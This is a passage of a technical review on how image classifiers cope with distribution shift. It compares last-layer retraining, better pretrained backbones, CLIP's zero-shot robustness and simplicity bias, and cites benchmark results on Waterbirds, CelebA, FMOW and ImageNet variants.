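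Except on FMOW, the satellite dataset, the best group DRO networks also gained nothing from a new head, so their original heads were already about as good as their features allowed. FMOW's held-out images come from the same later years as its test images, so refitting also adapted the head to changes over time. Group DRO had thus mostly found a better head, using group labels on the training images. Those images therefore contain enough information to find good head weights once the groups are labeled.

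Other results from the same experiments show that a whole network's score can be a poor guide to the quality of its features. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The network trained without the penalty scored about 5 points below the best network when both used their original heads, but it scored highest when the heads were replaced. On several datasets, long training with group DRO or similar methods greatly reduced worst-group accuracy, and a new head restored it. Late in training, the head had come to rely more on the spurious cue, while the backbone kept the information about the core feature.

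Features learned by ordinary training also retain the spurious cue. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a head to predict the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as that of a new head for the bird, so ordinary training had made both easy to read from the features.

It is less clear that the good features come from ordinary training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a head on balanced Waterbirds images and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds raises this to 92.9% at best. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same control on DomainBed. The result on Waterbirds is nearly the opposite because ImageNet pretraining had already supplied most of the bird features. The high baseline also weakens the comparison with group DRO, since two methods that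 both start at 88.2% have little room to produce different features. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

FMOW is a better test because satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs and fine-tuning clearly improved the features. The robust methods still gave at most a slight advantage after refitting. The chest X-rays of CXR-14 are an exception to this view. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue is the drain that doctors insert to treat one. A new head often did no better than the original, so the last layer's weights do not seem to be what limits those networks.

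Training choices can damage features too. Random erasing, which blanks out part of each training picture, lowered the scores of refitted heads on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the blank patch often covers the whole bird but rarely the whole background. On FMOW, MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, cut worst-group accuracy from 42% to 30%, measured after refitting the head.

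### Why the held-out data matter

In 2023 Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training set, which they called a "free lunch". The result is surprising because a new head fitted on biased data should learn the same bias. In the earlier example of a bird cue and a background cue, logistic regression would give the background zero weight if it matched the label half the time in the held-out data, but the same large weight again if the correlation were the same as in training.

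In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that retraining the last layer on held-out data helps by avoiding *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so a head fitted on collapsed features would serve small groups badly. The features of held-out images do not collapse in this way, because the backbone never trained on those images. Gradient descent on these features should then slowly approach the *maximum-margin* boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest example, and this might treat the groups more equally.

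The hypothesis failed at both steps. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by tr(Σ_A Σ_R†)/K, which goes to zero under full collapse. Here K is the number of classes, Σ_A is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_R is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The value did not go to zero on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar on training and held-out images. The new heads were also still some way from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

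A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly on Waterbirds, where the correlation was below 0.3. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that accuracy follows the average margin more closely than the smallest one.

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set separately. They removed images so that the small groups ranged from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out images. A new head gave a clear gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. With the benchmarks' natural imbalance in both sets, a new head made no clear difference or made things worse. The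 worst-group accuracies of ordinary and refitted networks were also correlated, on average above 0.9 on Waterbirds and about 0.75 on CelebA.

The improvement LaBonte and colleagues got from retraining the head was not free, because it depended on their experimental setup. On Waterbirds, they took their held-out images from the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced like those of the test set. On CelebA, they balanced the classes by showing the network the rare class more often, which makes ordinary training perform badly and leaves a lot of room for a new head to improve the results.

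Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a related method that needs no group labels on the images it trains on, balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct label, and also corrects for class size. If γ is 4, a waterbird on land that the network gets wrong, with p = 0.10, counts about 30 times as much as a waterbird on water with p = 0.95. A biased network's errors come mostly from the small groups, so the effect is close to adding more images from those groups.

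These results narrow the practical claim but do not refute the claim about features, which another of the experiments supports. When Hill and colleagues trained a whole network on CelebA with extra weight on the rare class, worst-group accuracy was very poor. Training a new head on class-balanced images raised it to about the level of the best ordinary network, so the features were still good and the original head was the problem.

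The method needs someone who knows, or can guess, which cue is spurious and can find examples where that cue and the label don't go together. A few hundred labelled images may be enough, which is far less work than labelling a training set. Hill and colleagues say that DFR probably sets the limit for what last-layer retraining can do without such labels. They also point out that nobody can fully explain why ordinary training learns the core feature at all when the spurious one would be enough.

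### A similar pattern in a robot model

The same pattern may extend beyond classification. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned it on simulated tasks one after another, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks. The model kept its skill at earlier tasks in familiar scenes, but in changed scenes, for instance with a new camera angle or different lighting, its success on an earlier task often fell to nearly zero after it had learned one or two more tasks.

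To test whether the model's features had lost the necessary information, they fitted linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it was handling. They fitted one set of probes on familiar scenes and tested it on both familiar and changed scenes, and they fitted a second set on the changed scenes. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average position and negative for anything worse.

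The probes carried over from familiar scenes did worst of the three in 96.6% of the comparisons for the wrist and 92.9% for the object. For the object, their median R² was −1.32 on features that combine vision and language and −3.33 on features from the module that produces movements. Refitting the probes on changed scenes recovered much of the accuracy, though usually not all, which shows that the features still contained information about the positions that the old weights could no longer extract.

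This looks like head error, with some caveats. The readout that failed was a probe the researchers had fitted. They did not refit the part of Pi0 that moves the arm, so nobody knows whether refitting it would restore the lost skill. They also fitted the probes by least squares with no penalty on large weights. Such a probe can go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs even after a modest change in the features, so the very negative scores may exaggerate the problem. The evidence also comes from a single model and one training run. The object's position is better evidence than the wrist's, because Pi0 receives the state of its own arm as an input and could pass on the wrist's position without using the cameras.

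### Cues that a new head cannot remove

A new head can only use the features it receives. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for traces of the spurious cue after DFR. On Waterbirds they confirmed DFR's main result, with accuracy on waterbirds on land rising from 72.9% to 92.6%. They also tested ISIC, a collection of skin photographs used to classify lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. Le and colleagues therefore pasted patches into malignant images for validation and testing.

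| Test group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under the original head, and that group's accuracy improves by 21 points after refitting. But benign lesions without a patch then have the lowest accuracy, so by the usual definition, which takes the lowest group accuracy under each head, worst-group accuracy rises only from 64.4% to 77.7%. The new head misses far fewer cancers but raises many more false alarms.

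Much of this may have little to do with patches. Benign lesions make up 88% of the training images, but the new head was trained on equal numbers of each class, so it is more likely to classify any image as malignant. Among images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rises only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original head was also equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, which is odd if it used patches as strong evidence that a lesion was benign.

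Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. The new head gave zero weight to some of the patch-only features, but it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are a rough tool and warn against generalising from one dataset.

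Whether such features do harm depends on how they mix the two cues. Let c describe the lesion's appearance, and let s be 1 if the patch is present and 0 if not. If one feature computes c + s and another computes s, a linear head can subtract the second from the first and recover c exactly. A feature that switches from the lesion to the patch when the patch is present behaves more like (1 − s)c + s. With the patch present, this equals 1 whatever the lesion looks like, so no weights can recover c from it. The head then has to rely on other features that still encode the lesion's appearance, and if there are none, the error is feature error.

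The accuracies above 95% on patched images do not show that the network had such features. All the real patches are on benign skin and all the pasted ones are on malignant skin, and the new head trained on examples of both. If the features distinguish real patches from pasted ones, the head could classify these images correctly without using the lesion.

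## The view that better pretrained representations carry across shifts

If features mix a core cue with a spurious one so thoroughly that no classifier head can separate them, only a better backbone can help. Engineers usually choose a pretrained network for its accuracy on a familiar benchmark such as ImageNet. Choosing this way helps under shift only if the networks that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data. This pattern holds surprisingly regularly across many datasets, and much of the case for better pretrained features depends on it.

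### Accuracy on the line

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made ImageNet-V2 and a similar repeat test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then tested models from a decade of research. Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line summarises the results:

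new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original images. The line predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and the network scored 67.0%.

The slope of the line is above 1, so each point gained on the original images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If the drop in accuracy had come from years of tuning models to the original test images, part of each later improvement should have disappeared on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got back almost exactly their original scores. Small differences in how people select photographs had lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

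In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracies on a *probit* scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On the ordinary scale, a straight line can't hold at low accuracies. For example, one method from before deep networks scored 35.1% on the original ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues' line predicts that it would score 18.8% on the new ones, but it scored 24.1%.

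In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. iWildCam consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras at new locations.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
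| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it.

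Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class scatter normally around the point yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then correct with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). Now let a shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add a vector of length β in a random direction Δ to μ. Substituting these into the formula gives

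Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers fall on one line. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 95% drops to 87.5%, and 80% drops to 72.2%.

The last term does not vanish if the direction of the shift is related to what the classifier has learned. On Waterbirds, the shift removes the link between background and label, but ordinary training puts a large weight on the background. The term is therefore large and negative, and its size depends on how much weight each classifier gives the background. Pretraining can have the opposite effect. Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can end up above the line if the pretraining data contain information about Δ.

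Real data also include clear exceptions. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44. The simple model assumes that a shift only rescales the spread of the data, and noise that is equally strong in every direction breaks this assumption for images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

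Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift negatively correlated. A plausible reason is that a model can fit mislabelled examples only by giving weight to irrelevant features. Those weights may do little harm on familiar data, but they reduce accuracy once a shift changes the features.

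A tight line also limits what a benchmark can test. Refitting the head on Waterbirds lowered mean accuracy by about 4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 18, because the new head stopped relying on a cue that was useful in training. If the two accuracies rise together for every model on a benchmark, dropping such a cue can't explain why some models do better than others there. A tight line on ImageNet-V2 is therefore good evidence that better networks do better on slightly harder photographs, but weak evidence that they do better when a spurious correlation no longer holds.

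### Effective robustness

A model can do well on shifted data simply because it is a better model overall. To separate this from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard accuracy of x. They fitted the line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. With Recht and colleagues' simpler formula, the ResNet-152 above has an effective robustness of 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points.

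High effective robustness isn't always useful. Networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test scored by the worst frame among neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50s with this training averaged 8.5 points lower on that test than ResNet-50s without it. These networks were above the line mainly because their standard accuracy had fallen even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under the shift, and want both numbers to be positive.

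"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used some technique meant to make them robust. On natural shifts, meaning shifts between sets of unaltered photographs, most of these techniques gave no effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's standard ImageNet accuracy predicts. This agrees with the DomainBed results on training objectives. The main exception was training on more data, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above its predicted accuracy, and several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above theirs. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy, so a larger dataset was not enough on its own.

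A model can become much more accurate under shift and still have no effective robustness. On the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, a network that improves from 76% to 83% on ImageNet gains about 8 points on the new images, and its effective robustness stays at zero. The claim that better features carry across shifts therefore has a modest version, in which both accuracies rise together, and a stronger version, in which shifted accuracy rises by more than the line predicts.

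Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and got different results on different datasets. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, pretraining raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted test data, but the line relating the two accuracies was the same as for networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps networks recognise objects from many angles. This would help in iWildCam, where the wildlife cameras are in new positions, but not in FMoW, where satellites take every picture from overhead. They did not test this explanation.

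### Zero-shot CLIP

The best evidence for the stronger version came from CLIP. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each picture's features would be close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification. To build the head, the user writes a phrase such as "an image of a lion" for each class and passes it through the text encoder, whose rescaled output becomes that class's weights. A zero-shot CLIP classifier is therefore a linear head on image features, like the heads discussed earlier, except that its weights come from text.

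Radford and colleagues also fitted an ordinary head to the same image features by logistic regression on the ImageNet training set. The table compares the two heads with Noisy Student, one of the strongest ImageNet models of the time, which was trained on ImageNet and 300 million other images.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
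| Noisy Student | 88.3% | 80.2% | 74.7% | 47.6% | 84.9% |
| CLIP, head fitted on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot head | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 77.2% |

Zero-shot CLIP is 12 points behind Noisy Student on ImageNet but 14 points ahead on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy. For the zero-shot classifier, with 76.2% on ImageNet, that line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNet-V2. The classifier scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness, the accuracy above the line's prediction, is about 5.7 points.

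The fitted head has much less effective robustness. It scored 75.9%, which is 1.3 points above the 74.6% predicted by the line. Even this gap is uncertain, because no model used to fit the line scored above 83% on ImageNet. Since the features are identical, effective robustness can't be a property of features alone.

Fitting the head raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, while average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly. The fitted head did better on ImageNet and its close copy, ImageNet-V2, but not elsewhere. Radford and colleagues fitted heads on between 1 and 128 labelled images per class and found that effective robustness gradually fell as the number grew. With 16 images per class, the fitted head matched the zero-shot head on ImageNet but was less robust.

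Some of the published gains come from the choice of class names. On frames from YouTube videos, the zero-shot head scored 95.2% and the fitted head 68.7%. The zero-shot head could use the dataset's own class names, such as "person", while the fitted head had only ImageNet's classes, so predicting "person" required adding together its results for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. When both heads used ImageNet's classes, the difference was insignificant.

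A head built from text can also be weaker than the features it uses. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88.4%, below the 92.5% that logistic regression scored on raw pixels. The same CLIP features reached 99.2% with a head fitted on labelled digits, so nearly all of the zero-shot error came from the head.

Fitting to one dataset explains only part of the accuracy lost under shift. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without further training, which was possible because ImageNet covers the same classes. Nothing in their training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test images over the repeat collection. The networks still lost accuracy on the repeat collection, though less than networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the new images also seem to be harder.

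Later work narrowed the CLIP result in two ways. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that CLIP has higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, but reports that it generally has no advantage on the other kinds of shift tested. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison that measured shifts from YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, as well as from ImageNet, and found no model significantly more robust than the others. The choice of starting dataset matters because effective robustness compares accuracy on two datasets, and ImageNet accuracy is not really in-distribution accuracy for a model that never trained on ImageNet.

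Crabbé and colleagues also looked for what distinguishes robust features, comparing 16 CLIP image encoders with less robust networks of the same architectures. Most of the robust encoders had a few *outlier features*, with values far larger than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, the average of ((hᵢ − m)/s)⁴ over all features hᵢ, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the features for one image. Normally distributed features have a kurtosis of 3. Networks trained only on ImageNet had a kurtosis near 3, as did CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet images, which were not robust either.

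Outlier features could therefore help identify robust networks without any shifted data, but their absence doesn't show that a network isn't robust. CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost their outlier features and still kept significant robustness. The number of different human concepts a model represents, such as objects and textures, was a less useful sign, because robust and non-robust CLIP models both represented many.

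### Changing the backbone or the head

The CLIP comparison keeps the features fixed and changes the head. To see how much the backbone contributes, we also need to vary the features while fitting the heads the same way. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite image and chest X-ray datasets. The networks differed in architecture, size and pretraining. They again fine-tuned each network as usual and tested it with its original head and with a refitted one.

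With the original heads, in-distribution accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly on the two datasets with strong spurious cues. On Waterbirds, many networks scored about 20% on the worst group, largely regardless of their mean accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45% had the best worst-group accuracy, although a ConvNext XLarge had the highest mean accuracy, at 96.2%.

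Worst-group accuracy with refitted heads rose almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy on every dataset except the chest X-rays. In-distribution accuracy seems to reflect the quality of the features, while worst-group accuracy with the original head also depends on how the head weights them. This makes sense on Waterbirds because the background alone gives about 95% accuracy on the training distribution, so a network needs some ability to recognise the birds to score higher.

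The table directly compares the worst-group accuracy of two of the networks on Waterbirds. One is the usual ResNet-50, pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The other is ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the full collection of almost 22,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000.

| Backbone | Ordinary head | Refitted head | Gain from refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
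| ResNet-50 | 68.8% | 91.1% | 22.3 points |
| ConvNext Large | 88.9% | 97.2% | 8.3 points |
| Gain from changing the backbone | 20.1 points | 6.1 points | |

Compared with the ResNet-50 with its ordinary head, changing only the head gains 22.3 points and changing only the backbone gains 20.1. The starting score varied by about 2 points between training runs, so neither change is clearly better. Refitting the head requires held-out images with group labels. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set contains 532. Changing the backbone requires no group labels, but it does require a larger network pretrained on more data.

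The combined gain is 28.4 points, well short of the 42.4 that the separate gains add up to, but each change removes about the same fraction of the errors whether or not the other has already been made. Refitting divides the error by 3.5 on the ResNet-50 (from 31.2% to 8.9%) and by 4.0 on ConvNext Large (from 11.1% to 2.8%). The shortfall therefore doesn't show that the two changes mostly fix the same errors, and an engineer who can make both should expect both to help.

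If we treat the refitted head as the best available, the table also gives rough values for feature error and head error in the worst group. The ResNet-50 has a feature error of 8.9 points and a head error of 22.3, while ConvNext Large has 2.8 and 8.3. Changing the backbone therefore gained 20.1 points, about 14 from lower head error and only 6 from lower feature error, even though both ordinary heads were trained on the same biased images. Similarly, in the invented example with a bird cue and a background cue, ordinary training gave the background less weight when the bird cue was reliable enough.

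The comparison has a serious weakness, which Izmailov and colleagues point out. ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as classes. A network that has already learned to tell these species apart only needs a head that sorts them into waterbirds and landbirds. A ConvNext Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94% accuracy on the worst group with a refitted head and no training of its backbone on Waterbirds, compared with 88.2% for the ResNet-50. Training the ConvNext backbone on Waterbirds raised its accuracy only to 94.3%. The two backbones also differ in architecture and size, so the table can't show which difference mattered.

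The balance between the two changes is very different on CelebA. With ordinary heads, the ResNet-50 scored 44.0% on the worst group, and the best of all 78 networks scored 51%. Refitting the ResNet-50's head raised its score to 89.4%. A better backbone therefore did little to make up for an ordinary head, although part of the gain from refitting probably came from correcting the class imbalance. With refitted heads, ConvNext Large reached 92.2%, 2.8 points more than the ResNet-50.

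A better backbone also helped on the satellite images, which look little like ImageNet photographs. With a refitted head, the ResNet-50 scored 41.6% in the worst region, and a ConvNext Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored 50.6%. This 9-point gain was far larger than the gain from any robust training method on these images. The best previous result on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 47.6%, though that result did not use held-out data to fit a head.

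Izmailov and colleagues also varied only the pretraining of a ResNet-50. Without pretraining, the network did badly on Waterbirds and the satellite images even after refitting, but pretraining made much less difference on CelebA. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet labels worked best overall, though three methods that learn from unlabelled images came close. Vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend, so the choice between them mattered less than the network's accuracy.

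### Newer comparisons

The large gain on PACS from a bigger DINOv2 network, mentioned earlier, came without labels in pretraining. But the best kind of pretraining seems to depend on the test. Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 changes of style or weather, each at five strengths. Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, made networks more robust than supervised pretraining on a larger dataset. Supervised pretraining was slightly ahead in Izmailov and colleagues' study, but they measured the worst-group accuracy that a new head could get from the features, whereas Dünkel and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses as an image changes.

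Dünkel and colleagues also found that visual state-space models, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence, were more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. But the ranking of models changed with the kind and strength of the shift. The backbone that performs best in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow, and an average over all conditions would hide this.

An engineer choosing a backbone can't predict its accuracy on new data from the line alone, because the line's slope and position differ between shifts, and finding them normally takes labelled data from the new distribution. Some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data instead, for example from a model's confidence or from how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on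 artificial corruptions such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts. For natural shifts, a labelled sample of the new data is still the safer way to compare backbones, and it can also be used to fit a new head.

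## The view that one training run learns too few features

The better backbones in the last section came from more pretraining data, a newer architecture or a larger network. Some researchers think that ordinary training also misses useful features that the same network could have learned from the same data. Missing a feature hardly lowers accuracy on the training distribution, where other features predict the label just as well, but after a shift the missing feature may be the one that still predicts it.

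### Simplicity bias

A network gets almost no correction from examples it already classifies confidently. With two classes and the logistic loss, the correction falls fiftyfold as the network's confidence in the correct label rises from 50% to 99%. Once the network can predict the training labels from an easy cue, it therefore gets very little training signal for learning a harder one. Researchers call the resulting preference for easy cues *simplicity bias*.

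Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how simple a cue is by the number of linear pieces in the best decision boundary that uses it. A linear cue needs one piece, a single threshold between the classes, while a "5-slab" cue needs four because the classes alternate in five bands. They trained networks on data with one linear cue and 49 slab cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear cue between test examples reduced the networks to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab cues changed neither the predictions nor the confidence scores. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear cue from the training data, the same networks learned the slab cues and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

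The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. A network trained on the photographs alone told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Four kinds of network, including a ResNet-50, used only the digits when trained on the stacked images.

Networks can learn the easy cue instead of a more reliable one. In another experiment, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the linear cue and 100% using the slab cues. The networks scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions to the linear cue one by one, much as the Waterbirds network fitted its 56 waterbirds on land.

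Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, given a linear cue, a 3-slab cue and many noise inputs. After training, the hidden weights on the linear cue are larger than those on the slab cue by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a wide enough margin, so learning stops once the linear cue separates the examples by that margin. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they gave a rigorous one for networks of this kind.

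Shah and colleagues explain failures on real data by assuming that spurious cues are usually the simple ones. Waterbirds doesn't fit this assumption well. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network predicted the background and the bird was the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.1% on the same backgrounds without birds. The network relied on the spurious cue in both versions of the task, even though the bird and the background can't both be the simpler cue.

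### Reading the harder cue from the features

Shuffling a cue tests the whole classifier, so if the predictions don't change, the backbone may never have learned the cue, or the head may be ignoring a cue that the backbone does compute. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on three sets of stacked images, which they call *Dominoes*. The top half was always a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determined the label, was a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the set. They trained ResNet-20s from random weights on images whose top half matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then fitted new heads on balanced images.

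With a 100% match, the original classifiers scored zero on the worst group, as simplicity bias predicts. With 95% or 99%, the refitted heads did almost as well as networks trained on the bottom halves alone. A few exceptions in the training data were therefore enough for the backbone to learn the harder cue. Even with no exceptions, the refitted heads did well on the digits and the clothes, and failed only on the cars and trucks, where the core cue was much harder than the spurious one.

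A control experiment weakens the result for clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted heads on the full images. These heads scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. When the networks were trained on full images with a 100% match, the refitted heads scored about 99% on the digits but about the same as the control on the clothes and vehicles. Features for telling zeros from ones evidently help to tell coats from dresses, so success on the clothes isn't evidence that the network learned anything about clothes. In two of the three datasets, then, a perfect spurious cue seems to have stopped the network from learning the core one.

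The loss can also be gradual. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort digits into five classes, each with its own colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy. A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%.

| Training images in their class's colour | Original head | Refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
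| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When the match is 95% or lower, nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from errors in the head. At 99.5%, the refitted head still misclassifies about 20% of the worst group, so the features themselves have become worse.

### Features from several training runs

Dominoes has one easy cue and one hard one, but real images contain many cues of similar difficulty, and which ones a network learns may depend on chance. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, tested this by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then joined the features from all the runs into one list and fitted a single linear head on it.

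Their theory explains why this should help mainly on new data. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest loss that any linear head can reach with features Φ on distribution P. Adding features can't raise this value, because the head can give them zero weight, so C_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C_P(Φ₁). If two training runs both find features with the lowest possible loss on P, the combined features have that same loss. This equality may not hold on a different distribution Q. If every waterbird in the training photographs shows both a flat bill and webbed feet, one run may learn the bill and another the feet, and combining them doesn't lower the loss on those photographs. In new photographs where water hides the feet, only the bill features are useful.

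Real networks only approximate this, since they don't reach the lowest possible loss. Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and fitted heads for three other tasks, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, using labelled images from each. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of thousands of species.

| Backbone | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
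|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
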